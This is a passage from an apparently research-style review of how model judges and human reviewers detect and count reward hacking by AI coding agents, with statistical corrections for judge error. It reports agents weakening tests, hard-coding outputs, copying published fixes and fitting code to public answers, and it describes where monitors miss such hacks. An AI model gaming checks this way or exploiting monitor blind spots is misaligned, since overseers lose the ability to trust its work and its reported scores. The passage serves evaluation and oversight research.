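Finally, the model judges treated some hacks as poor engineering. The researchers suspected that their definition of reward hacking caused this, but the pattern persisted when they repeated the analysis with a more directed prompt.

In all three cases, the judge could see the relevant conduct and rated it acceptable. In the patched clock case from MALT, by contrast, the judge missed the decisive line. More time or a longer memory might prevent that kind of oversight, but it wouldn't necessarily change which conduct the judge accepts.

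The judges did better when they quoted the suspicious code, worked out its consequences and compared it with what an honest agent would have done. One judge, for example, identified a test that would always pass because it compared two identical values. A rubric could require these steps and state that a user's approval counts only if the user knew about the shortcut. Deshpande and colleagues didn't test such a rubric, so it is unclear how many of the missed hacks it would catch.

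The mistake about user acceptance may also be less common on benchmarks, where there is usually no user to approve the agent's work. It matters more for transcripts of people using coding assistants.

Models can also be stricter than human labelers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the model judges called reasoning deceptive more often than the human labeler did. Making judges stricter in general could therefore improve one kind of label and worsen another.

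### Mechanical hacks and hacks that depend on context

Deshpande and colleagues divide hacks into "syntactic" and "semantic" ones. A syntactic hack exploits the mechanics of the evaluation, for instance by weakening a test or returning stored answers to known inputs. A semantic hack appears to meet a requirement but defeats its purpose, so a labeler has to understand that purpose.

The models scored from about 0.6 to 0.95 on syntactic categories but only from 0 to 0.4 on semantic ones, such as style manipulation, information leakage and tool abuse. The scores cover only transcripts that a model had already flagged correctly, and they measure how well the model's description of the hack matched the human label for its type. Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each description matched, with instructions to be generous. The low scores therefore show that the models often misidentified the hack, but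 they don't measure how often the models missed it altogether.

When the researchers ran a model repeatedly on tool abuse transcripts, it gave each transcript the same verdict every time, but tool abuse was one of the categories where the models' descriptions rarely matched the human labels. On runtime manipulation, the models' own runs agreed only 57.1% of the time. The human reviewers also rejected more samples in that category, so it seems to be hard for both humans and models.

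Part of the gap may come from the instructions. The engineers had the full list of 54 types of reward hack, which includes flooding code with comments, importing unused libraries, and extracting the solution approach from the task description. Many programmers would call the first two bad style and the third ordinary work. The researchers withheld the list from the models to avoid biasing them, and instead gave them a general definition of reward hacking with four examples, including changing tests and hard-coding outputs. A model that labeled excessive comments as poor engineering rather than reward hacking applied its instructions reasonably, even though the label counted as an error.

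A fairer test would give human and model labelers the same rubric. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) did this for simpler labels, such as the type of action an agent took at each step and the stage at which it failed. A model judge and three annotators labeled 200 transcripts, with each annotator taking a different third. The judge agreed with the annotators on about 94.2% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.929. Kappa ranged from 0.858 to 0.980 across the three annotators, but because they labeled different transcripts, the study can't show whether that range reflects the annotators or the transcripts.

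A shared rubric probably helped, but these labels also require less judgment than deciding whether an agent gamed a task. Two other results suggest that agreement can also be high on reward hacks when the cases are clear. The judges in Gabor and colleagues' study made almost no errors on programming problems with sound tests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which covers reward hacking outside coding, Gemini 2.5 Pro and doctoral students with safety expertise disagreed on at most 2 of 40 cases for each model tested.

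Gabor and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for larger projects. They note that other researchers found judges substantially less accurate on SWE-bench, where agents work in large codebases, than on contest problems. The goal in a contest is usually to produce correct output for every valid input, but a labeler judging work in a large codebase may need to know why a test or time limit was there.

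### What developers report about their own judges

AI developers also use model judges to check their published benchmark scores, but they report much less about how the judges compare with people. For the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the coding-model developer Poolside built a judge to detect two tricks: finding the solution in a project's version history and finding it on the web. After review by the judge and by people, Poolside found no significant reward hacking. The report gives no figure for how often the judge and the people agreed.

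Poolside calibrated a model judge on human-labeled transcripts and ran it after every evaluation (*Introducing Laguna S 2.1*, 2026). Near the start of the later training stages, the judge flagged fewer than 2% of transcripts. It later flagged more than 50% on the SWE-bench family of tasks.

When staff read the flagged transcripts, they found that the model had looked up the project behind the task and applied the published fix. Poolside considers this good behavior for a coding agent in practice, although it makes the benchmark less informative. The staff and the judge thus agreed about what had happened, but there was still a question of whether to call it a hack, given that the agent had internet access. Poolside then added an instruction not to use solutions found online, and the flagged rate generally fell below 2% again, with some exceptions. The instruction also made the label easier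 to justify, because an agent that copied a fix was now breaking a stated rule.

For the final scores, Poolside inspected the transcripts that the judge had flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not missed hacks. Two other checks could reveal missed hacks. Poolside used AI agents to help analyze all the transcripts, and experts reviewed every transcript from one high-scoring run on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The expert review is especially useful because people read transcripts that the judge had cleared. But Poolside doesn't report what the experts found, how many labeled transcripts it used for calibration, or the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It did publish all the final transcripts, so outsiders could label a sample and estimate sensitivity and specificity themselves.

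OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is more open about the weaknesses of its automated labels. It warns that labels for disallowed content may be imprecise, particularly for rare behaviors, and that the judge for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision. A monitor also rates the severity of misaligned behavior by coding agents inside the company from 0 to 4. Misaligned behavior is a broader category than reward hacking, though OpenAI did see the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. The monitor has assigned the highest level only to synthetic cases that OpenAI created to test it, which show that it can detect examples its developers thought of but not how often it would miss a real one.

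OpenAI also checks its forecasts by having GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of real ChatGPT conversations and comparing the rate of misaligned behavior with the rate in the original conversations. The rates typically differed by a factor of 1.5. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but it can't validate the labels. If the automated labeler missed the same kind of behavior in both sets, the two rates could match and both be too low. In its discussion of coding agents, OpenAI doesn't report comparing the monitor's labels with human reviewers' labels.

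### Whether people are worse on long transcripts

These comparisons all treat the human label as correct, but people may be the worse labelers when transcripts are long. Appen's *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point* concedes that manual inspection "does not scale cleanly" across thousands of long transcripts. Appen sells human review and worked with Poolside on detecting reward hacks, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 125 hours to read one of the 2.5-million-token logs that Dubois and colleagues describe. Reviewers have to search and skim instead, and could easily miss a single line.

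This objection doesn't explain the results on TRACE. The researchers limited groups to ten transcripts because several models could read only 200,000 tokens, which suggests that a typical transcript had 20,000 tokens or fewer, an amount the engineers could read. And in the misses that Deshpande and colleagues describe, the judges had often noticed the conduct and excused it, so the disagreement didn't arise because a tired reader had overlooked something.

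Models also have trouble with long transcripts. According to Do and colleagues, their judges had weak results on instruction following because the task requires tracking every action through long log files. But the human annotators had to do the same. A majority vote of three people corrects one person's mistake, but if two of them overlooked the same action, a judge that detected it would be marked wrong.

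The objection is strongest when a person has labeled a long transcript legitimate. Someone who labels a transcript a hack can usually point to evidence that another person can check in minutes, but a "legitimate" label may mean only that the labeler didn't find anything. So if a model flags a transcript that a person cleared, a second person should look at the lines the model cites before anyone counts the flag as a false alarm.

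Researchers could settle the question by planting hacks in transcripts ranging from a few thousand to a few million tokens and having people and models label them under the same rubric. The correct labels would then not depend on either group's judgment. No published study appears to have done this. TRACE contains planted hacks, but its longest transcript has only 49 messages.

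## How the choice of model judge changes the count

Two model judges can label the same transcripts under the same rubric and still produce different hacking rates. *BAITBENCH* shows how this happens, because it gave every judge the same prompt and evidence and published the verdicts by agent and task.

Seven agents took part: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each attempted 180 tasks, and the judges labeled 1,258 runs in total. In each task the agent writes code that predicts a value from a table of data, and a planted shortcut raises its score on the public test set but fails on a held-out set. There are three kinds of task:

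- **Entity overlap.** Each row belongs to an entity, such as a user, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test set. An agent can look up an entity's past values instead of predicting from the row's other features.
- **Near-duplicates.** Each public test row has four almost identical copies in the training data, so an agent can copy the answer from one of them.
- **No signal.** The features are random numbers and the answers are coin flips. An agent can consistently beat 50% only by fitting its code to the public answers.

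For each run, the judges saw the agent's log, its final code, its written summary, and its scores on the public and held-out sets.

| Task | Runs | Claude Opus 4.6 flags | GPT-5.4 flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | 418 | 339 (81.1%) | 351 (84.0%) | 96.7% | 0.887 |
| Near-duplicates | 420 | 301 (71.7%) | 308 (73.3%) | 97.6% | 0.941 |
| No signal | 420 | 49 (11.7%) | 88 (21.0%) | 86.4% | 0.521 |
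| All | 1,258 | 689 (54.8%) | 747 (59.4%) | 93.6% | 0.872 |

The researchers later had a third model, GLM-5.2, label every run. It flagged 749 (59.5%) as reward hacks, two more than GPT-5.4. But the two models agreed on only 96.4% of runs, labeling about 45 differently.

Claude and GPT-5.4 both flagged 681 runs. GPT-5.4 alone flagged another 66, and Claude alone flagged another 8. All 8 are from the no-signal task. On the other two tasks, GPT-5.4 flagged every run that Claude did, plus 19 more.

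### The task with no signal

The published counts for the no-signal task are enough to rebuild the table of verdicts.

| | GPT-5.4 flags it | GPT-5.4 does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude flags it** | 41 | 8 |
| **Claude does not flag it** | 47 | 324 |

This table has 365 agreements, two more than the paper reports, probably because the judges could also answer "unclear". GPT-5.4 flagged most of the runs that Claude flagged, but more than half of its flags were on runs that Claude did not flag. Of the 55 runs that only one judge flagged, GPT-5.4 flagged 47 and Claude flagged 8. McNemar's statistic for this split is 27.7, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

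Kappa was low on this task because the judges disagreed more often, not because hacks were rare. Chance agreement was about 72%, almost the same as the 71% on the entity-overlap task, where kappa was 0.887.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to different thresholds for when a gap between the public and held-out scores is too large to be luck. The one-way split fits this explanation. Different thresholds alone would not produce the 8 runs that only Claude flagged, but Claude might not flag some of those runs if it read them again.

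The evidence was also harder to interpret. In all 41 runs that both judges flagged, the judges relied on the agent's conduct during the run rather than on an exploit visible in its code. The steps they cited spanned a median of 52% of the interaction. When an exploit was visible in the code, as it often was on the other two tasks, the judges cited a median of 9% of the lines.

The effect on individual agents was uneven. Each rate below comes from 60 no-signal runs.

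| Agent | Rate by Claude Opus 4.6 | Rate by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 11.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash's hack rate is two and a half times as high when GPT-5.4 judges the runs as when Claude judges the same runs. Its rate is about half of Claude Opus 4.6's with Claude as the judge, and almost as high as Opus's with GPT-5.4. Switching from Claude to GPT-5.4 also moves Sonnet ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Kimi no longer has the lowest rate. These two changes in rank depend on one or two runs each, so they are weak evidence of which agent hacks more.

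The order of the agents is more stable across all three tasks. Claude flagged 109 runs by each of the two Gemini agents, while GPT-5.4 flagged 126 by Flash and 115 by Pro. The other agents rank the same under both judges.

### Leniency toward a judge's own family

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were agents in the study as well as judges, so each might have been lenient toward models from its own developer. Comparing the two judges' flag rates directly can't show whether they were, because Claude flagged fewer runs than GPT-5.4 for every agent.

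The researchers therefore used the four agents from other developers as a baseline. On those agents' runs, GPT-5.4's rate was 4.7 percentage points higher than Claude's. If neither judge favored its own family, the gap should be about the same for the Claude and GPT agents. The gap was 5.6 points for the two Claude agents, which suggests that Claude was lenient toward them by 0.82 points (95% interval −2.50 to 4.16). For GPT-5.4's own runs it was 2.2 points, which suggests leniency of 2.51 points (−0.14 to 4.88).

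Both intervals include zero, so the researchers found no significant favoritism. The two estimates point toward leniency, even though the paper gives the Claude result as −0.82 and the GPT result as +2.51. The signs differ because the paper subtracts GPT-5.4's rate from Claude's in both cases. The intervals are also consistent with a bias of 4 or 5 points, about as large as the overall difference between the judges.

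The test assumes that the judges would otherwise differ by the same amount on every agent. This is doubtful, because in the no-signal results they differed by 20 points on Gemini 3 Flash and 7 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 may have produced fewer borderline runs.

Yan and Kjolstad (2026), in *TensorBench*, handled the same problem with a special rule for the two agents that shared a model with a judge. Their agents add features to a software library and write some of the tests themselves, so an agent can pass by writing tests that any code would pass. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 checked all 1,393 runs for such tricks. Yan and Kjolstad calculated each agent's rate of these tricks only from the runs that their rules for combining the verdicts could settle. The rate was 1.5% or less for five of the seven agents.

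Leaving out disputed runs can bias the measured hack rate. In the no-signal task of *BAITBENCH*, Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 363 runs and flagged 41 of them as hacks, or 11.3%. That is lower than either judge's own rate, because GPT-5.4 labeled most of the disputed runs as hacks.

### The human audit

The reviewers who supplied the 31 human labels in *BAITBENCH* did not see the judges' verdicts. After the researchers excluded cases where the reviewer or either judge was unsure, 25 remained. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of them (76%).

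The cases were mostly difficult, so this isn't an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy. That would require a random sample of cases, either overall or from each cell of the verdict table.

The audit also doesn't show which judge is closer to human judgment. The researchers say they focused on cases where the judges disagreed, but Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 23 of the 25 usable cases. In the other two, each judge matched the person once. The audit therefore doesn't settle how large a gap should count as a hack.

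### Larger differences between judges

In *Incident-Arena*, four judges scored the same 2,272 attempts to repair faulty systems, and the share each flagged ranged from 15% to 68%. Each judge labeled every attempt honest, suspicious or exploit, and the table counts the last two as flags. The table also gives each judge's rank correlation with GPT-6 Astra, a measure of how similarly two judges order the attempts from least to most suspicious. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

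| Judge | Flagged | Kappa with GPT-6 Astra | Highest kappa possible at these rates | Rank correlation with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0.121 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0.204 | 0.22 | 0.854 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 0.307 | 0.33 | 0.642 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | – | – | – |

The kappas are very low, but they are close to the highest values possible with such different flagging rates. The published figures imply that Opus 5.5 flagged at most about 20 attempts that Astra did not, while Astra flagged more than 1,000 that Opus 5.5 did not. As their rank correlation of 0.854 also suggests, the two judges largely agreed about which attempts were more suspicious, but Astra flagged attempts on much less evidence. Raising the cutoff for Astra's scores would probably make their labels agree much more often. Changing the cutoff would help less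 with Opus 5, whose ranking of the attempts was less similar to Astra's.

Refusals can also change the count. Of the 3,000 trials, Opus 5.5 refused to label 696 and Opus 5 refused 138. If a judge refuses more often when a transcript contains suspicious commands, its rate for the remaining transcripts will be too low. The table compares the judges on the same trials by including only those that all four labeled, but the rates for all 3,000 could be different.

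*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used three open-weight judges to check whether coding agents had found or remembered a published fix instead of writing their own. The judges disagreed most about whether a shortcut had succeeded when the agents had no internet access. For one DeepSeek agent on the benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, all three judges found a successful shortcut in 14.4% of runs, a majority found one in 25.2%, and at least one judge did in about 39%. A study using just one of these judges could therefore have reported any rate from 14.4% to about 39%.

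Nearly all the successful shortcuts in those runs involved memory, so the judges had to infer from the agent's reasoning where the code came from.

### Replacing a judge between two reports

Developers regularly replace their judges with newer models, which can change the measured hacking rate. In *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% of the attempts and its successor, Opus 5.5, flagged 20.2% of the same attempts. If a developer used Opus 5 for one report and Opus 5.5 for the next, the hacking rate could appear to rise by about a third even if the agents behaved as before.

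A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the older version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of older and newer open-weight models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference was too small to be sure of on a larger, more typical set. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each.

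Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

- If the new judge's scores are all higher or lower but the order is the same, adjust the scale.
- If the order has changed, score the old items again, because no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order.
- If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, don't use it for that task.

They estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which of these has happened. The test should use the same kind of material that the judge will label, because the Mistral model that failed on proposals could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

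A newer judge may not be more accurate, either. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how well successive versions of MiniMax's models chose the better of two responses. They found no significant change in accuracy in nine comparisons between consecutive versions.

When judges differ mainly in their thresholds, researchers can choose a separate cutoff for each. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) does this because its judges, which score reward hacking from 0 to 10, use different parts of the scale. For each type of task, the researchers set each judge's cutoff so that it wrongly flags 5% of legitimate examples. This makes the false positive rates comparable, but one judge may still catch more hacks than another. The method also requires examples with trusted labels.

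### Relabeling old transcripts

A developer that has kept its old transcripts can measure the effect of a new judge by having it relabel them. The transcripts are fixed, so any difference between the old and new labels comes from the change of judge. The developer can then estimate how much the agent's behavior has changed by comparing the new judge's labels on the old transcripts with its labels on the new ones.

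Suppose a developer uses the Claude judge in its first report and gives Gemini 3 Flash's rate on the no-signal task as 13.3%. A year later, the developer uses the GPT-5.4 judge on a hypothetical successor and gets 25%.

| | Labels by Claude Opus 4.6 | Labels by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's transcripts | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| New agent's transcripts | not measured | 25.0% |

When GPT-5.4 judges both the old and new transcripts, the hacking rate falls from 33.3% to 25.0%. The rate almost doubles between the two reports only because the judge changed. Changing the judge added 20 points and hacking fell by 8.3 points, which together give the reported rise of 11.7 points. With only 60 runs per agent, the decrease could easily be due to chance, but there is no longer any evidence of an increase.

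If the old judge is still available, the developer should use it to label the new transcripts too. Both judges' counts might fall by different amounts, or one might fall while the other rises, in which case the conclusion depends on what each judge treats as a reward hack. The developer should also run each judge twice on some transcripts to measure how many labels change by chance.

Relabeling a random sample may be enough to compare two judges. If they disagreed as often as Claude and GPT-5.4 did on the no-signal task, having both label the same 200 transcripts would measure the difference between their hack rates to within about 5 percentage points. Giving each judge a separate set of 200 would widen the margin to about 7 points, because the two sets might contain different numbers of hacks.

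The difference between two judges can vary with the model being judged, so measuring it once and subtracting it from every later result is unreliable. In *BAITBENCH*, switching the judge from Claude to GPT-5.4 on the no-signal task added 20 points to Gemini 3 Flash's hacking rate but only about 3 to GPT-5.4's. *BAITBENCH* also tested whether asking agents to reflect on the validity of their experiments reduced hacking. For that test, GLM-5.2 labeled both the new runs and the matching old ones, so a change of judge couldn't affect the comparison. The rate was 49.3% without the reflection and 56.3% with it, although Kimi's runs account for most of that increase.

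Some models change without notice, so a developer may not know that its judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) proposes having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Since the examples never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests on chatbot responses, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials and never attributed the change to the system being evaluated.

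A stable judge can still be misleading if it makes different mistakes on different agents. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) had three judges decide whether code by 35 versions of a coding agent solved 250 real software issues, and compared their verdicts with test results. The judges accepted more of the failed solutions when the agent was more capable. They were not looking for reward hacks, but the same could happen if more capable agents write hacks that are harder to recognize. A single judge's count of hacks would then fall as agents improved, even if the true rate stayed the same.

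The study by Ludwig and colleagues found a similar problem with reward hacks. Two of the researchers and the panel of three judges labeled the same transcripts of a Qwen agent on 100 tasks. In some runs, the agent was told to write an original solution. With internet access, this instruction reduced the rate of successful shortcuts from 91% to 10% according to the panel, but only from 88% to 33% according to the people. The panel nearly matched the people when shortcuts were common, but it missed 23 of the 33 they found after the instruction, which made the instruction look more effective than it did under the human labels. The researchers favored tasks where the agent's results had varied, so these rates don't represent the whole benchmark.

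## From imperfect labels to a reported rate

When an evaluator counts a judge's flags, the total includes false alarms and leaves out missed hacks. These errors rarely cancel out. The share of transcripts that a judge flags depends on how common hacks are and on both of the judge's error rates:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the sum is the hacks the judge catches, and the second is the legitimate transcripts it flags by mistake.

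METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows how large the second part can be. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found 18 reward hacks in 789 runs, or 2.3%, and its judge had a false positive rate of 4.6% and a false negative rate of 16.7%. If those 18 were all the hacks, a judge with these error rates would catch about 15 of them and wrongly flag about 35 of the 771 legitimate runs. The raw flag rate would be 6.4%, nearly three times the true hacking rate.

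The false negative rate is uncertain. It equals 3 missed hacks out of 18, and if METR measured it on these runs, its 95% interval is about 4% to 41%.

Raw flags can also understate a real change. If the true rate fell by half, from 2.3% to 1.1%, this judge's flagged rate would fall by only 14%, from 6.4% to 5.5%.

When hacks are common, the raw flag rate understates how many there are. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the share of hacks at which the flag rate switches from too high to too low. This share equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, or about 22% for METR's judge. If half of all transcripts were hacks, the same judge would flag only 44% of transcripts.

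### Correcting the flagged rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can work backwards from the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for prevalence:

estimated prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

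For METR's judge, this is (0.064 − 0.046) / (0.833 − 0.046), or 2.3%. The calculation only returns the number it started from, so it doesn't confirm METR's count.

The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is made up of transcripts that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose METR's judge flags 6.4% of 789 new transcripts, and the evaluator takes the error rates from a separate calibration set of 771 legitimate transcripts and 18 hacks. The corrected rate is 2.3%, plus or minus about 2.9 percentage points. The data would be consistent with no hacking or with a rate above 5%.

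Almost none of that uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, even though it was estimated from just 18 hacks. When hacks are rare, a small error in the false positive rate matters much more than one in the sensitivity, because the false positive rate applies to nearly every transcript. Lee and colleagues recommend labeling a small pilot set and then dividing the remaining human labels unevenly between hacks and legitimate transcripts. For a judge like METR's, nearly all of those remaining labels should go to legitimate transcripts.

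Even so, the correction can take more human labeling than working without the judge. Under its formula, this evaluator would need about 2,600 labeled legitimate transcripts to estimate the hacking rate to within 1 percentage point, no matter how many new transcripts the judge read. People could reach the same precision without the judge by labeling about 860 random transcripts.

The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged rate is lower than the false positive rate. If METR's judge flagged 4% of a new set, the estimate would be −0.8%. That could be chance, or the judge might have a lower false positive rate on the new transcripts than on the calibration set. An evaluator who reports the result as zero should say that the formula gave a negative number.

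A judge that misses most hacks may flag nothing, and then the correction can't help, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero. This happened in the main result of *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied a judge of customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. When such a judge does flag something, the true rate could be several times the flagged rate. The paper calculates that a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%, but offers this only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity by type of defect and not by turn of conversation.

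### Using one correction for several agents

The correction still works if hacks are more common in the calibration set than in the new transcripts, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Those rates may differ when an evaluator reuses the correction for another agent.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. The judges decided whether models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

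The correction made the error worse because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. The correction divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which uses human labels from the model under evaluation. It starts from the rate that people found in a labeled sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's flagged rate differs between that sample and the full set:

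estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full set − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is small when the judge is unreliable, so the estimate stays close to the human labels. Suppose people find hacks in 3% of a random sample, while METR's judge flags 7% of the sample and 6% of the full set. The best weight is about 0.35, so the estimate is 3% + 0.35 × (6% − 7%), or about 2.7%. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler concludes that no estimator is very trustworthy when the judge is that poor.

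### Which transcripts people check

Many evaluators have people review the flagged transcripts instead of applying the statistical correction. This review removes false alarms but leaves missed hacks uncounted. In the GPT-5 example, reviewing only the judge's flags would give 15 hacks, a rate of 1.9%.

Reviewers can estimate the number of missed hacks by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts and reviewers confirm 210 of them, for a rate of 2.1%. The reviewers then read 200 of the 9,700 unflagged transcripts and find 2 hacks. If 1% of unflagged transcripts are hacks, the judge missed 97, and the rate rises to about 3.1%.

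Two hacks are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the share of hacks among unflagged transcripts runs from about 0.12% to 3.6%, or between 12 and 346 missed hacks.

| | Low end | Estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed hacks among flagged transcripts | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Missed hacks among unflagged transcripts | 12 | 97 | 346 |
| Total | 222 | 307 | 556 |
| Hacking rate | 2.2% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
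| Judge's sensitivity | 95% | 68% | 38% |

Each hack in the sample represents 48.5 unflagged transcripts, so one human mistake changes the estimated rate by about half a percentage point. It is therefore worth having a second person read the sampled transcripts, especially any the first person labels a hack.

If the reviewers had found no hacks in the sample, the unflagged transcripts could still contain about 145, and the true rate could be about 3.5%. To be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than 21 hacks, a tenth of the number confirmed, they would need to read about 1,300 unflagged transcripts without finding any.

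Reviewers can find missed hacks more efficiently by reading a larger share of the transcripts that the judge scored just below its cutoff, but they then have to weight each group's hack rate by the group's size. Suppose 700 of the unflagged transcripts have borderline scores and 9,000 have low scores. Reviewers read 100 from each group and find 8 hacks in the borderline group and none in the other. The estimate is 8% of 700, or 56 missed hacks. Treating the 200 transcripts as a single random sample would give 4% of 9,700, or 388.

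The overlap between two detection methods can also help estimate how many hacks both missed. In METR's trial of two filters on the same runs, the model judge found four hacks and the check for high scores found three, with two in common. The score check caught half of the judge's hacks. If it caught half of all hacks, there were six in total, including one that neither method found. This calculation assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently. If some hacks are hard for both to detect, the true number is higher. The estimate is also very rough because it is based on so few hacks.

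### What published human checks can show

In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a judge based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of those as reward hacks, or 3.6% of all runs. The same judge had caught 95% of known hacks by other models at a similar false positive rate. If it also caught 95% of this model's hacks, it probably missed no more than one or two.

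However, the test set couldn't include hacks that had escaped every earlier search, so the judge's true sensitivity is probably below 95%. At the 83% implied by the GPT-5 figures, the 14 confirmed hacks would correspond to about 17 in total. A review of unflagged runs for reward hacking would have been a more direct check, but METR's report doesn't mention one.

CAISI had people validate every case of successful cheating that it reported, but it warns that its tool may have missed others. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem. It found no such cases for four other models. Without knowing the tool's sensitivity, a reader can't tell how many cases, if any, it missed in those models. CAISI therefore describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute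 claims about how any model behaves.

Appeals can bias a rate downward too. The Terminal-Bench team announced that an agent judge would check all passing runs submitted to its leaderboard and that any reward hack would score zero. Submitters can challenge a label. They have good reason to contest false alarms but little reason to report hacks the judge missed, so appeals will mostly remove flags.

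### Combining several labels

When several judges read each transcript, the evaluator needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one label. The table applies four rules to judges with the error rates from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, assuming that 2.3% of transcripts are hacks and that the judges' errors are independent. The last column gives the rate after people review every flag and correctly remove the false alarms.

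| Rule | Hacks caught | Legitimate transcripts flagged | Flagged rate | Rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 83.3% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Any of three judges | 99.5% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 2.3% |
| At least two of three | 92.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| All three | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The same verdicts could produce a published rate from 1.3% to 15.1%. If nobody is going to review the flags, the majority vote comes closest to the true rate. If people will review them, flagging a transcript whenever any judge does is better because it misses almost nothing. Gabor and colleagues took this approach, but it requires reviewers to read about 1,510 of every 10,000 transcripts, compared with about 270 under a majority vote.

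People could also review only the transcripts on which the judges disagree. If the judges' errors are independent, this would find 99.5% of the hacks with almost no false alarms, but reviewers would have to read about 1,380 transcripts.

These advantages shrink when judges share errors, as the leading models often do. If all three made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would give the same result as a single judge, and people would have no disagreements to settle. CAISI averages its judges' scores to reduce the effect of an occasional mistake by one of them.

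### GSO's detector

The GSO (General Software Optimization) benchmark uses majority voting with a single model. In its tasks, agents try to make real codebases faster. A submission succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup.

Shetty and Jain (2025) added a detector for reward hacks. It gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's code change, the agent's code change and a short rubric. GPT-5 labels each case several times independently, and the majority verdict becomes the label. The detector also reports the share of verdicts that match the majority as a confidence score. Shetty and Jain tuned the system and its rubrics by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

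Taking the majority of repeated verdicts reduces random errors but can reinforce consistent ones. Suppose GPT-5 has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging a legitimate change each time it reads it. A majority of five verdicts would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if GPT-5 misreads another legitimate change and has an 80% chance of flagging it, the majority would be wrong about 94% of the time. The confidence score would usually be high in both cases, because it measures how consistent GPT-5's verdicts are.

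The manual checks covered only hacks that the detector had found. The post doesn't report the number of verdicts per case or the detector's sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can't correct its rates.

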